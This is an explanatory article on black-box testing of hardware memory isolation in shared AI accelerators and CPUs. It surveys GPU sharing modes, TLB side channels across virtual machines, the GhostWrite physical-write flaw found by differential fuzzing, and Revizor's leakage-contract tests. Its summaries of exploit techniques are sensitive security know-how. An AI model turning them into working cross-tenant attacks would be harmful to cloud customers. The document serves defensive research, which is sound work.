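# External black-box testing of hardware memory isolation in AI accelerators

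## How accelerators keep programs' memory apart, and what an outside tester can see

An AI accelerator is a chip built to do the large amounts of arithmetic that machine learning requires. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit, or GPU. These chips are expensive, and one program often leaves much of a chip idle, so cloud providers let several customers run programs on the same one. These customers are called tenants, and they have no reason to trust one another. Hardware memory isolation is the set of mechanisms that keeps each tenant's programs out of the others' memory. External black-box testing tries to check those mechanisms by running programs on a finished chip and comparing the results, without the manufacturer's design files.

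A company rents a seventh of a GPU and loads onto it a language model that was expensive to train, along with whatever its users type in. It does not know who has the other six sevenths. Can those tenants reach its memory? The cloud provider will most likely point to documentation from NVIDIA, the chip's maker. That documentation describes several isolation boundaries, which are lines across which neither side should read, change or infer the other's data except by permitted means. Each way of sharing a chip has its own boundary, and the guarantees differ.

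### Virtual addresses, page tables and faults

Every byte of memory has a physical address, a number that identifies its place in the memory chips. Ordinary programs use virtual addresses instead, and hardware called the memory management unit (MMU) translates these into physical addresses whenever a program reads or writes memory. The MMU works in fixed-size blocks called pages. Each program has a page table in memory that lists the physical page for each virtual page, along with permissions such as read-only.

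Suppose two programs, A and B, both read virtual address 20,580 on a system with 4,096-byte pages. Since 5 × 4,096 is 20,480, that address lies 100 bytes into virtual page 5. A's table maps virtual page 5 to physical page 812, so A's read lands at physical address 3,326,052. B's table maps it to physical page 90, so B's read of the same virtual address lands at physical address 368,740. If A then reads address 24,676, which is 100 bytes into virtual page 6, the MMU finds no entry for that page in A's table, so it stops the access and raises a fault.

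B cannot reach physical page 812 through any of its virtual addresses because no entry in B's table points there. Nothing in this scheme marks the page as A's, so the protection depends on the tables being correct. A single wrong entry in B's table would be enough to let B reach the page.

Looking up a table on every access would be slow, so the MMU first checks a small cache of recent translations, the translation lookaside buffer (TLB). Isolation can fail here too. Zhang, Allen and colleagues (2023) point out in *TunneLs for Bootlegging* that hardware usually doesn't keep TLB entries in step with the table, so system software has to remove the stale ones. Suppose it takes physical page 812 away from A and gives it to B, but A's old translation is still in the TLB. A would continue to read page 812, which now holds B's data, and anyone who inspected the two tables would find them correct.

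NVIDIA's GPUs follow the same scheme on a larger scale. Zhang and colleagues reconstructed the page-table format from driver code, one old public document and dumps of GPU memory. They describe a 49-bit virtual address and a table of up to five levels, which the MMU walks from the top down until it finds the entry it needs. Pages are 4 KB, 64 KB or 2 MB, and ordinary allocations generally get the largest. Each running GPU program has its own address space and page table, together called a GPU context. NVIDIA's user guide to its partitioning feature compares a context to a process on a CPU.

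The page size matters to a tester because the MMU checks whole pages. A program whose array ends partway through a 2 MB page can read past the array, up to the end of the page, without a fault. This is a bug in the program, but it doesn't cross an isolation boundary because the whole page belongs to the same context. A tester who sees an out-of-bounds read succeed has to rule this out before calling it a failure of hardware isolation.

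Liu, Cui and colleagues (2026) explain in *Characterization-Guided GPU Fault Resilience in NVIDIA MPS* that the result of touching an unmapped address on NVIDIA's GPUs depends on how the program allocated its memory. With an ordinary allocation, the driver doesn't try to repair the fault, and the program dies. With managed memory, which the processor and the GPU can both address, the driver at first reserves only a range of virtual addresses. When the GPU touches one of them, the driver finds a physical page, copies the data from the host if necessary, and lets the program continue after a delay. A missing entry therefore doesn't always mean that access is forbidden, because the driver may simply not have mapped the page yet. Fatal faults of this type are common. Liu and colleagues cite a reliability study of more than 2.1 million hours of use of NVIDIA's H100 GPU in which MMU faults made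 up 94% of all GPU faults.

### Two reads, and who sets the rules for them

A GPU runs thousands of threads at once on compute units that NVIDIA calls streaming multiprocessors. When a thread reads a virtual address, the request goes first to a small TLB near its compute unit. If the translation is missing there, the request moves to larger TLBs shared by more of the chip. Jin, Guo and Zhang (2026), in *Exploiting TLBs in Virtualized GPUs for Cross-VM Side-Channel Attacks*, mapped this hierarchy on NVIDIA's A10, a GPU that cloud providers often divide among customers. Each pair of compute units has a 16-entry first-level data TLB, each cluster of units has a second-level one, and the whole chip shares a third-level one.

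If all of them miss, the GPU's MMU walks the page table of the context that made the request. That table is stored in the same GPU memory chips as the tenants' data. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes the entry the MMU finds, which holds the physical page number and a few flags. One flag makes the page read-only and another marks it as privileged. A two-bit field shows where the page is, with 00 and 01 for the GPU's memory and 10 and 11 for the host computer's memory. If the page is in the GPU's memory, the read goes there and the data comes back to the thread.

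In the second case the request has to leave the GPU and is checked again by the IOMMU, a unit on the host that does for devices what an MMU does for programs. It translates the addresses a device presents and blocks those the device may not use. *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) describes a faster variant for devices that support it, the Address Translation Service. The device sends a virtual address to the IOMMU, receives the physical address in reply and stores it in its own cache. Later requests for the same page carry the physical address directly. This saves a good deal of time, but the host now depends on the device to present only addresses it has legitimately received.

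The IOMMU sits between the GPU and host memory, so it does not stop one tenant's program from accessing another's data inside the GPU. A machine may also have an IOMMU but not use it effectively. Zhu (2017) noted that its use was optional and that the operating system decided how it behaved, and presented ways for code on an NVIDIA GPU to bypass it. That work is nine years old and is weak evidence about present systems, but it is still worth asking a provider how the IOMMU is configured.

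The driver runs on the host with the privileges of the operating system's kernel. It allocates GPU memory and writes each context's table, which the GPU's MMU then enforces. Lin and colleagues describe another privileged component on NVIDIA GPUs, a small processor that runs NVIDIA's firmware and handles start-up, configuration and resource management. A tenant's code has the lowest privilege and can change any of this only through requests to the driver.

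B could therefore read A's data either because the driver wrote a bad table entry or because the hardware misapplied a good one. B's program cannot tell which happened, because a user program cannot read the table. The number of tenants that depend on one driver also matters. When a provider separates customers with containers, which package a program with its own files but run on a common operating system, all the customers use the same GPU driver. Nazaraliyev and colleagues found this on Grace Hopper, NVIDIA's combined processor and GPU, where containers are the only way to assign partitions of the chip.

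### What each way of sharing a GPU promises

The simplest way for programs to share a GPU is to take turns. Each program keeps its own context, and the hardware scheduler rotates among the contexts, so programs from different contexts never run at the same time. With Multi-Process Service (MPS), a server process combines the work of several client programs into a shared context so that they can run at the same time, which makes better use of the chip when each program is small.

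NVIDIA's virtual GPU software, vGPU, has a manager program in the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, a level below the tenants' operating systems. The manager divides the GPU's memory among the virtual machines and gives each machine the compute units in turns lasting milliseconds. Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides the compute units as well as the memory, splitting one GPU into as many as seven hardware partitions that run in parallel. On the A100, the first GPU with MIG, the smallest partition gets a seventh of the compute units and an eighth of the memory.

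The claims in the table below come from NVIDIA's *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes* (2025), its *When to Use MPS*, its overview of vGPU, and the introduction to its MIG guide. The first covers how programs take turns on a GPU under Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing containers.

| Way of sharing | How tenants use the chip | Claim about memory | Claim about faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-slicing in Kubernetes | In turns | No memory isolation | No fault isolation |
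| MPS | At the same time, through one server | Fully isolated address spaces | A fatal fault reaches every client on the affected GPUs |
| vGPU, time-sliced | In turns, from separate virtual machines | Strong hardware isolation, with a fixed share of memory for each | Strong fault isolation |
| MIG | At the same time, on separate parts of the chip | Separate paths through the entire memory system | Fault isolation between instances |

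The first row seems to conflict with NVIDIA's guide. Programs that take turns have separate contexts, and the guide lists a distinct address space and fault isolation among the properties of a context. Yet the Kubernetes page says that time-slicing provides neither memory isolation nor fault isolation. AWS's *Use time-slicing with NVIDIA GPUs on Amazon EKS* also warns that time-slicing provides no memory or compute isolation, and recommends MIG to customers who need it. The most likely explanation is that "memory isolation" has two meanings. The page tables may well be separate while nothing reserves a share of memory for each program, so one program can use up memory that another needs. NVIDIA does not define the term on that page, however, so a customer would be wise to assume that time-slicing provides neither kind of isolation. A leak between time-sliced containers would be a useful finding,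 but it would not show that NVIDIA had broken a promise.

Sources disagree about whether MPS isolates its clients' address spaces. NVIDIA claims that it isolates them fully. Zhang and colleagues write that it provides no address-space isolation, and Wang and Oswald repeat the point in their 2024 survey, *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems*. A more recent analysis by Liu and colleagues may partly reconcile these accounts. They found that the clients share one context, but they describe it as holding address spaces, in the plural. Separate page tables inside a shared context would be consistent with both NVIDIA's claim and the critics' concerns.

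The dispute matters less in practice than it seems. An MPS server normally accepts programs from only one system user, and NVIDIA describes the mode that admits several users as "dropping isolation between users". An illegal access by one client can also crash all the others. Liu and colleagues report that driver release r610 lets operators confine faults to fixed groups of compute units. Even with that option, nobody in this exchange, including NVIDIA, recommends plain MPS for tenants who distrust one another.

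MIG comes with the strongest claim of isolation. NVIDIA's guide says each instance has "separate and isolated paths through the entire memory system" and lists the parts of those paths: the ports of the on-chip interconnect, the banks of the second-level cache, the memory controllers and the address buses of the memory chips. That list does not cover the entire memory system. It omits TLBs, and Zhang and colleagues found that MIG instances share the last-level TLB. The guide also says the separate paths let a tenant's work run at a predictable speed whatever its neighbours do. A promise of predictable speed is different from a promise of secrecy, though the two overlap a good deal, since a neighbour that cannot slow a program down has one less way to signal to it or watch it.

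A GPU instance has its own memory, but an operator can subdivide it into compute instances that share its memory and copying hardware. On two recent GPUs in NVIDIA's RTX PRO line, several virtual machines can also take turns within one MIG partition. NVIDIA claims hardware isolation between partitions in that mode, but only time-sharing within each. A customer told that a service "uses MIG" therefore needs to ask whether other tenants are in separate GPU instances, in compute instances of the same GPU instance, or in virtual machines that take turns within the same partition.

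### Reading memory and inferring from it

The customer's question, whether other tenants can reach its memory, covers two kinds of failure that need different tests. In a direct access failure, a program reads or writes memory it has no right to access. In the example above, B would read the contents of physical page 812. A side channel is an indirect trace, such as timing, from which one program can infer another's activity or data. Without accessing page 812, B might detect that its own translations are no longer in a shared TLB and infer that A has been active.

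Jin and colleagues used such traces to identify which web page a user of another virtual machine was browsing, with an accuracy of up to 91%. Their program ran in one of several virtual machines sharing a GPU through vGPU. It filled the last-level TLB with its own translations before its turn ended, then timed its accesses on its next turn to see which translations were gone. The pattern of missing translations let them identify the page. They needed no privileges beyond ordinary control of their own virtual machine, which had to be on the same physical GPU as the victim's.

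Jin and colleagues reported this to NVIDIA, which decided that the issue was not a bug but told them that newer designs would isolate the TLBs better. NVIDIA's position is defensible on a narrow reading of the documentation, because it claims only memory and fault isolation for vGPU, and no program read another's memory. A person whose browsing leaked might expect a stricter standard, noninterference, under which changing one party's secret changes nothing another party can observe beyond what is expressly permitted. None of the pages used for the table above includes that guarantee.

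A side channel that two programs use on purpose is called a covert channel. One program, which has access to a secret, deliberately causes delays or evictions, and the other reads them as a code. Wang and Oswald describe the usual setup as a "trojan" that sends and a "spy" that receives. This attack is harder than one using an ordinary side channel, because the attacker must first get the sending program onto the victim's side. Covert channels are convenient for testing, since the tester controls both programs, knows exactly what was sent and can count the errors. A working covert channel is solid evidence that the two sides share some hardware, but it does not show that the same hardware would leak information from a victim who is not trying to signal.

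### How much of the machine a tester can get at

What a test can show depends on the tester's access, and there are roughly four kinds. The first is that of a tenant, who can only run user programs. These programs can allocate memory, read it back, time the reads and record errors, all with an ordinary customer's permissions. A test that uses only this access is fully black-box.

A tester in the second position controls the host's operating system and so can replace or modify the driver. This is grey-box testing, because the tester can see much that the hardware hides from tenants but still lacks the design files. Zhang and colleagues built a tool on top of NVIDIA's driver that copied out the GPU's memory, and they used it to find the page tables and edit single entries while a program ran. Lin and colleagues patched the open-source version of the driver to print each page table's location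 in memory. NVIDIA has published the source of its kernel modules, but part of the work happens in closed firmware on the GPU. This limited what Liu and colleagues could do. They contained memory faults by changing the open module, but closed software handles the faults that compute units raise, so for those they had to settle for restarting the affected program quickly.

The third position is physical access to the chip. Wang and Oswald sort the techniques by how much damage they do. Some only measure power draw or electromagnetic emissions. Others disturb the chip from outside with voltage glitches, clock glitches or heat. More drastic ones open the package to expose the silicon to a laser, and the most damaging probe or alter the circuit itself. The fourth and last position is access to the design files from which the manufacturer produces the chip. A reviewer could use them to look up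 whether a TLB has separate entries for each partition instead of guessing from timings, but manufacturers seldom let outsiders see them.

Most published work on GPU isolation lies between the first two positions, mostly for practical reasons. NVIDIA documents very little of the relevant hardware. Zhang and colleagues found only one public document on the format of GPU page tables, and it covered an older generation of chips. Wang and Oswald observe that closed drivers have pushed many research groups to reverse engineer such details. A university lab can buy a GPU, or rent a whole machine, and modify the driver without anyone's permission. Laboratory equipment for opening chips costs far more, and its results don't address the concerns of a customer worried about the next tenant, who has no physical access either.

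NVIDIA's promise concerns what an ordinary tenant can do, so a demonstration that needs a modified driver doesn't refute it. Testers therefore usually work in two stages, first studying the hardware and then attacking with only a tenant's access. Nazaraliyev and colleagues used a modified driver to learn how the hardware behaves, then assumed an attacker without administrator rights. Jin and colleagues used Zhang and colleagues' tools to map the A10's TLBs, then ran the attack from a virtual machine set up like a rented one. This method assumes that the chip in the cloud behaves like the chip in the lab, with the same driver version and settings. Zhang and colleagues removed most of that doubt by running the final stage on a commercial cloud.

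### Deciding that a result is wrong

From any of these positions, a tester still needs an oracle, a rule for deciding whether a result is right or wrong. If A fills its memory with a long random number and B, which has no other source for it, reads that number, isolation has failed. Most results are harder to judge. If B reads zeros from a fresh page, either the driver wiped the page or nobody had written to it. If B's read takes twice as long as the one before, the tester can't tell whether that is wrong, because NVIDIA doesn't publish how long it should take. The difficulty of judging results without a specification is called the oracle problem. One remedy is to design the experiment so that the tester knows in advance what each result would mean. Zhang and colleagues let the TLB store a translation, then edited the page-table entry to point to a different page. Next they made a series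 of accesses that would push the stored translation out if the TLB had the structure they supposed, and read the original address again. If the read followed the old translation, the TLB still held it. If it followed the new one, the TLB had dropped the old translation and their guess about the structure was right. They consider this method far more reliable than judging by timings.

A differential test doesn't require the tester to know the correct result. The tester runs two cases that should behave alike and treats an unexplained difference as a possible fault. Suppose someone in a block of flats suspects that her shower shares a pipe with the kitchen next door. She has no plans of the plumbing and doesn't know what the water pressure should be, but she can run the shower for a minute with the neighbour's tap shut and a minute with it open, and repeat the pair ten times. She has to repeat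 it because a boiler switching on at the wrong moment could also lower the pressure once or twice. If the pressure drops whenever the tap opens, the two flats share something, although it could be a pump in the cellar rather than the pipe. If the pressure holds steady, the flats may have separate pipes, or they may share one wide enough for a shower and a tap, and she would have to wait until the neighbour ran a bath to find out.

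## Differential tests of closed chips: comparing devices and comparing secrets

A differential test compares cases that should behave alike. A tester of closed chips can run the same program on several chips that follow the same specification and look for one whose results differ. This method suits direct access failures, because a wrong read or write shows up in the results. The tester can also run the same program twice on one chip, changing only a secret that the observer is not allowed to learn. This suits side channels, where every result can be correct while the timing or the state of a cache reveals information about the secret.

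Researchers developed both comparisons on CPUs. CPUs are easier to test than GPUs in nearly every respect, so these studies give a fair idea of how well the methods work under good conditions.

### The same program on eight processors

RISC-V is an open instruction set, a public specification of the instructions a processor accepts and the result each must produce. Any company may build a chip that follows it and may add its own instructions. The makers of most of the faster RISC-V chips keep their designs private.

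Processors that support the same deterministic instruction must all give the same result, whatever their internal design, so a tester can compare their outputs. In Michely's *GhostWrite vulnerability breaks integrity of T-Head RISC-V CPU* (2024), an announcement from the German research centre CISPA, group leader Michael Schwarz compares the idea to trying the code 0000 on five hotel safes. If four stay locked and the fifth opens, a guest can suspect the fifth without understanding locks.

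*RISCover* (Thomas, García Arribas and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to eight CPU models from three vendors: SiFive, SpacemiT and Alibaba's subsidiary T-Head. At the time, these were all the RISC-V processors on sale to consumers that could run 64-bit Linux. RISCover is a fuzzer, a program that tests a system by feeding it many partly random inputs. It runs as an unprivileged Linux program, so the test is fully black-box, and any other user of the machine could trigger the faults it finds. It misses faults that only privileged code can trigger, but those are less of a concern for a cloud customer.

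Nobody can try every possible sequence of instructions, so the fuzzer favors rarely used ones, which are more likely to have unnoticed faults. Thomas and colleagues counted how often each instruction occurs in 84,164 software packages for Debian, a version of Linux, and the fuzzer picks each instruction with a probability inversely proportional to that count. This weighting modestly reduced the time needed to find one processor-halting fault, from 26 seconds to 19. RISCover also tries encodings with no documented meaning, which make up about 14.5% of the possible four-byte encodings. A tester can restrict a run to these, which shrinks the search considerably.

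The numbers inside the instructions come mostly from a short list of awkward values, such as zero, negative numbers and the largest integer. The registers usually come from a set of five, so that one instruction often uses the result of another. A typical sequence has only three instructions. Longer sequences add little, because an early instruction often raises an exception and the rest never run.

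A server generates the sequences and sends each one to the chips with starting register values. Each chip runs the sequence and returns the registers and memory that changed, plus any exception. The server compares the replies and reports any sequence on which a chip's result differs from the majority. It immediately discards more than 99% of the results, and a person examines the rest to decide whether each difference is a security problem, a harmless bug or neither. This usually takes a few minutes at most because the sequences are so short.

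Some differences do not indicate a fault. An instruction that reads the processor's cycle counter gives a different number every time, and the operating system keeps changing values in certain pages that programs can read. RISCover unmaps such pages where it can. It also runs instructions on different cores of the same CPU and drops any instruction whose results differ between cores. SiliFuzz, a tool from Google, reports these differences instead, because it is meant to find individual chips with electrical defects. RISCover's filter could discard a real but intermittent fault, but at least one erratic fault got through. On a board with a SiFive processor, certain attempts to store zero wrote −1 instead, in varying widths. Thomas and colleagues traced this to the board's firmware, and the latest version corrects it.

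The tests ran at an average of 18,194 instructions a second on T-Head's C906 and 59,205 on its C908. Cascade, a leading fuzzer that works on design files in simulation, ran 110 a second on the published design of the C906 and 26 on that of the C910. The two tools run very different sequences, so their speeds are only roughly comparable. In general, though, a more complex design takes longer to simulate, while the finished chip usually runs programs faster, which explains the gap.

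### GhostWrite

RISCover found four vulnerabilities that an ordinary user could exploit. The worst, GhostWrite, affects T-Head's C910 and C920, and the fuzzer found it in less than a second. The fault is in a vector store, an instruction that writes to memory from the registers a processor uses to handle many numbers at once. The program supplies a virtual address, as it does for any store, but these two chips treat it as a physical address.

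Suppose program B from the earlier example runs the faulty store with the address 3,326,052. The MMU should find no such page in B's table and raise a fault. On the C910, the instruction would instead bypass the page tables, though both are correct, and write one byte to that physical address, which is 100 bytes into A's page 812.

The fuzzer exposed this when it ran the store with an address the program had no right to use. The C906 raised a fault, but the C910 did not. The C908 and two SiFive chips rejected the instruction altogether, so the informative disagreement was between two chips from the same vendor, T-Head. If the C906 had had the same flaw, the two would have agreed, and the fuzzer might well have missed it.

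The missing exception did not by itself prove that memory isolation had failed. Thomas and colleagues varied the address by hand and noticed that the operating system crashed when the address fell within the physical memory holding its kernel. In a controlled test, they then put a known value at a virtual address whose physical address they knew, made sure the processor had no cached copy, and used the faulty store to write a different value to the physical address. Reading the virtual address returned the new value in all 10,000 trials. The processor's counters recorded no TLB or cache misses during the write, which supports their conclusion that the instruction bypasses both address translation and the caches.

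An unprivileged user who can write to any physical address can take over the whole machine, and Thomas and colleagues demonstrated this on servers rented from the cloud provider Scaleway. The other three vulnerabilities, on the C906, the C908 and SpacemiT's X60, let any user halt the processor with a short instruction sequence. No data leaks, but everyone else on the machine loses their work. On the C906 and C908, the sequences also work from inside a container, and operating-system restrictions would probably not stop them.

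The researchers told T-Head in February 2024 and Scaleway in April. In August, Michely reported that no updates had appeared for any of the faults known by then. Intel and AMD can often fix a processor by updating its microcode, the internal instructions that control it, but these RISC-V chips have no such mechanism. The remedy for GhostWrite is to switch off the vector instructions entirely, which Linux has done on the affected chips since version 6.14. This slows memory copying by up to 33% and memory filling by up to 8% on the C910. On the C908, where the same remedy prevents the halt, copying slows by up to 77%. These are worst cases for single operations. Thomas and colleagues could not measure the effect on a full system because no Linux distribution yet used vector instructions in its kernel and standard libraries. The C906 has no remedy because its owner cannot switch off the extension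 that contains the fault.

T-Head's published design for the C910 omits the vector unit, so a careful reader would not have found GhostWrite in it. Thomas and colleagues ran Cascade for 14 days on the open designs of the C906 and C910, and it found neither GhostWrite nor the instruction sequence that halts the C906. A reviewer with the files T-Head used to make the chip might have done better, but an outsider cannot assume that a published design matches the silicon.

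RISCover needs more than one implementation of the same instruction set. Thomas and colleagues say the method loses much of its power when one vendor makes all the chips, which is the situation with GPUs. NVIDIA's machine instructions run only on NVIDIA's GPUs, so a tester can't compare them with another vendor's chips. A tester could compare successive generations, and judging by GhostWrite, two chips from one company can be enough, but the comparison would miss any flaw that the new generation inherits from the old one. Another option is to run a program on one chip in two forms that should give the same result. The security researcher Tavis Ormandy did this on x86 processors by inserting instructions that force memory operations to finish in order. That would work with a single vendor, but it can't catch a fault like GhostWrite, which behaves the same way in both forms.

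GPUs pose a further difficulty that a second vendor would not solve. RISCover runs one program and checks whether its results are right, but isolation on a shared GPU involves two tenants, and a fault may appear only when both are active. A tester would have to generate pairs of programs and control how they overlap in time.

### One processor, two secrets

Comparing chips also doesn't help detect side channels. Two processors can take different times to run the same instruction for legitimate reasons, so a timing difference between them is not evidence of a leak. The tester has to use the same chip, vary the secret, and check whether the timing changes.

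Most of the known side channels of this kind in CPUs come from speculation. To save time, a processor starts on instructions before determining whether they should run, or even whether the program is allowed to run them. If they should not have run, it discards their results. The data they loaded may still be in a cache, however, and a later program can detect it by timing its own reads. Meltdown, an attack published in 2018, let ordinary programs infer the contents of kernel memory this way.

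Oleksenko, Solt and colleagues (2025), in *Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak*, searched for such leaks with an extended version of Revizor, an open-source testing tool from Microsoft. Revizor previously ran its tests entirely inside the kernel. The extension lets it test the boundaries between virtual machines, between user programs, and between each of these and the more privileged software below. The tests check a form of noninterference. Only the victim's data changes between two runs, and the observer's measurements must stay the same.

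Almost every computer would fail this rule if it were applied strictly. When Linux returns from the kernel to a user program, it does not clear the caches, so the program can learn which addresses the kernel has just used. Linux's developers know this and accept it. A useful test has to ignore such leaks and report only the others, so it needs a list of what may leak, usually called a leakage contract. *AMuLeT* (2025), which applies Revizor's method to chips still in design, defines a contract as a description of what information might leak when a given program runs with a given input. A strict contract might allow only the traces that caches leave when instructions run in their normal order, while a looser one also allows the effects of mispredicted branches.

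The rule that Revizor checks can then be put in one line. Take a program p and two inputs, i and i′, that differ only in the victim's data:

If Contract(p, i) = Contract(p, i′), then Measure(p, i) and Measure(p, i′) must have the same distribution.

Contract is the leakage that a software model predicts and allows, and Measure is what the observer records on the real chip. The rule uses the model only to choose which pairs of inputs to compare. It never compares the model's prediction directly with the measurement, so the model can be far simpler than the chip. Revizor's model is an ordinary x86 emulator that records the victim's memory addresses and jumps.

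Here is how this works with small numbers, all of them invented. The victim's program reads a byte from an address and adds one to it. The contract allows the address to leak but not the byte. The tester tries three inputs:

- Input a has the byte 7 at address 40.
- Input b has the byte 7 at address 44.
- Input c has the byte 9 at address 44.

The model predicts leakage of 40 for input a and 44 for both b and c. If the measurements for a and b differ, the tester learns nothing, because the contract allows the address to leak. Inputs b and c have the same predicted leakage but different secrets, so their measurements should match.

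The tester runs the program 40 times with each of these two inputs. After every run, the observer checks which block of its own memory is in the cache, and always finds either block 3 or block 5. The table gives the counts for input b and two possible sets of counts for input c.

| | Block 3 in cache | Block 5 in cache |
|---|---|---|
| Input b | 36 | 4 |
| Input c, first outcome | 34 | 6 |
| Input c, second outcome | 8 | 32 |

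Because the chip is noisy, the runs do not all agree even when there is no leak. If the first outcome gave the true frequencies and the tester ran b and c only once each, the two runs would disagree 22% of the time (0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 0.85). A tool that tried millions of programs this way would overwhelm its users with false alarms.

Revizor therefore compares whole samples, using Pearson's chi-squared test. The expected count for each block is the average of the two samples. For each sample, the test squares the difference between each observed count and its expected count, divides by the expected count and adds up the results. In the first outcome, the expected counts are 35 and 5 and each observed count is off by 1, so the statistic is 1/35 + 1/5, or about 0.23. In the second, the expected counts are 22 and 18 and each observed count is off by 14, so the statistic is 196/22 + 196/18, or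 about 19.8. With an example threshold of 4, the tester would dismiss the first difference as noise and treat the second as a possible leak of the secret byte.

Larger samples give more reliable answers but leave time to test fewer programs. Revizor starts with 15 measurements per input. If the samples differ, it repeats the comparison with 40, then 160, then 320 measurements, and reports a violation only if the samples still differ at 320. Oleksenko and colleagues found that this method detected known leaks about ten times faster than using the largest sample every time.

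### What 88 machine-days turned up

Testing a boundary requires random code on both sides and a correct crossing in between, since a random sequence of instructions would almost never start a virtual machine. The researchers wrote templates that fix the order of the crossings and randomize the rest. For example, to test for leaks between virtual machines, the template runs the observer's machine, then the victim's, then the observer's again, with the host running briefly in between. The test is grey-box because it has extra control through a custom Linux kernel module, which sets up the page tables and virtual machines, turns off interrupts and clears the caches before measuring.

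Oleksenko and colleagues tested three Intel and three AMD x86 processors. Their 304 campaigns took 88 machine-days in total, covered almost 30 million random programs and made more than 20 billion measurements. Their tool detected every known leak that the set-up could have shown, and four new ones.

Two of the new leaks are serious, and both are in an AMD Zen 4 processor. In one, a virtual machine can infer another virtual machine's memory a bit at a time, provided the victim has used that memory recently enough for it to be in the cache. In the other, a user program can infer values from roughly the last 32 writes to memory, including those the kernel made. AMD assigned each leak a public vulnerability number, and mitigations are available. The test detected the leak between virtual machines without revealing its root cause, which the researchers did not yet know when they published. They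 noted that there might be simpler ways to trigger the same effect.

The other two leaks matter less. Each lets a user program speculatively read a register it should not be able to access. One register usually holds only the number of the processor core, and the other holds configuration settings. AMD does not plan to fix either leak because it doesn't consider the information sensitive, and Intel had already made the same decision about a similar case. The result is still useful because an external test contradicted AMD's statement in a white paper that its processors were not vulnerable to this type of leak.

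The campaign produced only two false positives, which the researchers traced to unusual bursts of noise. That count excludes violations the tool reported on an older AMD processor, which AMD could not reproduce on an equivalent chip with the same microcode and operating system. The researchers gave up trying to explain these violations. They may come from a real fault in one machine or from something peculiar to the set-up, and an outsider without the design files has little chance of finding out which.

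To measure how often the tool misses a leak, Oleksenko and colleagues repeated each successful detection ten times with different random programs. The tool found 85% of the violations within an hour and 98% within four hours, and it failed to find the violation in 4% of the repeats. These results are encouraging, but they measure the miss rate only for leaks that the tool had already found once. They exclude leaks that need conditions the generator never creates. For example, the tests did not cover memory that the two sides share, or attacks that train the processor's branch predictor across a boundary.

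The method can also check repairs. Linux developers had proposed a patch for a leak of old division results on AMD processors, then replaced it after other experts found it inadequate. Tests with Revizor showed that the rejected patch does not work and the final one does. The researchers also tried three defences against Meltdown. With each, a program that touched a kernel page would get a fault, so a test that checked only for faults would have passed all three. Marking the kernel's pages as absent in the page table did not prevent the leak. Erasing the entries completely stopped Meltdown, but a related leak remained until they also cleared the processor's internal buffers.

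A contract also defines in advance what counts as a failure, so two testers with different contracts can reach opposite conclusions about the same chip. A test of NVIDIA's A10 could well have missed the TLB leak that Jin and colleagues exploited if its contract allowed the victim's page addresses to leak, as Revizor's contract for kernels does. NVIDIA publishes no such contract for its GPUs, so a tester would have to write one and justify it.

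Porting Revizor to a GPU would also be hard for more practical reasons. The tool needs a model that can run the same random instructions as the chip. A ready-made emulator existed for x86, but NVIDIA does not publish a full specification of its GPUs' machine instructions, so a tester would have to reconstruct enough of it to build the model. The model could be rough, since it only has to record the leakage that the contract allows. Measurement is probably the bigger obstacle. On a CPU, Revizor takes over a core, switches off interrupts and data prefetching, and makes between 800 and 4,500 measurements a second. A tester has much less control over a GPU's hardware scheduler and closed firmware. Larger samples can compensate for some of the resulting noise in a statistical test, but the tester then gets through fewer programs.

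### A software decoder as the reference

A tester who has neither a rival chip nor a model of the instructions may still have a program that should produce the same output. Many devices decode video in special hardware because decoding in software is slow and drains the battery. *TWINFUZZ* (Leonelli, Crump and colleagues, 2025) tested such hardware by decoding each video both with the accelerator and in software, then comparing every frame pixel by pixel.

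The software decoder came from FFmpeg, a widely used open-source collection of video tools. Besides supplying the reference output, it helped the fuzzer choose which inputs to pursue. Fuzzers work best with a measure of code coverage, which is how much of a program's code an input reaches. If a small change to a video makes the decoder run code that no earlier input reached, the fuzzer keeps that video and builds on it. Nobody outside the manufacturer can measure coverage inside the accelerator, so Leonelli and colleagues used the software decoder's coverage instead. They assumed that two decoders for the same format must handle the same special cases, so a file that reaches an unusual branch in the software should also exercise an unusual case in the hardware.

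The researchers tested four platforms: a Linux computer with an Intel GPU, another with an NVIDIA GPU, and two Macs, one with an Intel processor and one with an Apple processor. The two decoders produced different output for about 12,000 test files, which the researchers sorted into 15 clusters according to which platforms each file affected. Most of the files caused a difference on only one platform, which suggests a fault in that platform's hardware or drivers. Only 11 caused a difference on all four, and the more likely cause there is software that the platforms share. As with RISCover, seeing where the outputs agree narrows down the cause somewhat, although two decoders can also be wrong in the same way.

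The fuzzer also found five memory-safety bugs, two in applications and three in drivers. Intel patched one and paid the researchers a reward. NVIDIA confirmed another but attributed it to FFmpeg. FFmpeg's developers agreed that their code had passed on a bad pointer, while the NVIDIA driver had tried to write through it without checking. Testing FFmpeg or the driver alone would probably have missed the problem.

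The researchers' most relevant finding for memory isolation came later, when they played their collection of damaged videos in ordinary programs. In Firefox on a Windows machine with an NVIDIA GPU, one file could display part of a different video playing in another tab, but only with hardware acceleration on. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, confirmed the leak. Isolation between browser tabs is a more modest guarantee than isolation between virtual machines, but one tab still should not have access to another's data.

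The evidence that the software's coverage guides the fuzzer through the hardware is indirect. As a control, Leonelli and colleagues fuzzed the software and the hardware separately, without comparing outputs. Neither version found any of the bugs in ten runs of 24 hours each. Both versions lacked the comparison of frames, and the hardware version also lacked the guidance from the software decoder. Without the comparison, neither could have detected a difference between frames, so their failure to find those bugs is not evidence that the guidance helps. The memory-safety bugs are better evidence, because the tool that detects them was running in both cases, but many of the full runs also failed to find them within a day.

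The causes of most of the differences remain unknown. A wrong pixel could come from FFmpeg, the drivers, the kernel, the firmware or the chip, and the test compares only the final frames. The researchers attributed one finding to the hardware layer: a pattern in badly decoded frames that reveals which decoder a machine has. They could not attribute any of the others to the kernel, the firmware or the chip. FFmpeg's developers said they expected most of the differences to come from the manufacturers' components, which they could not inspect either.

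This method suits video decoding unusually well because a standard fixes the correct output, and the decoders agreed exactly on the vast majority of the test files. It suits AI calculations less well. A GPU may add up a long series of numbers in a different order from a CPU, and rounding then produces slightly different results, neither of them wrong. A tester would have to tolerate small differences and could therefore miss a leak that changed the output only slightly. The comparison also detects leaked data only if it reaches the output. If a tenant reads a neighbour's memory and then completes its own calculation correctly, the two outputs will match.

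### How far the methods have reached GPUs

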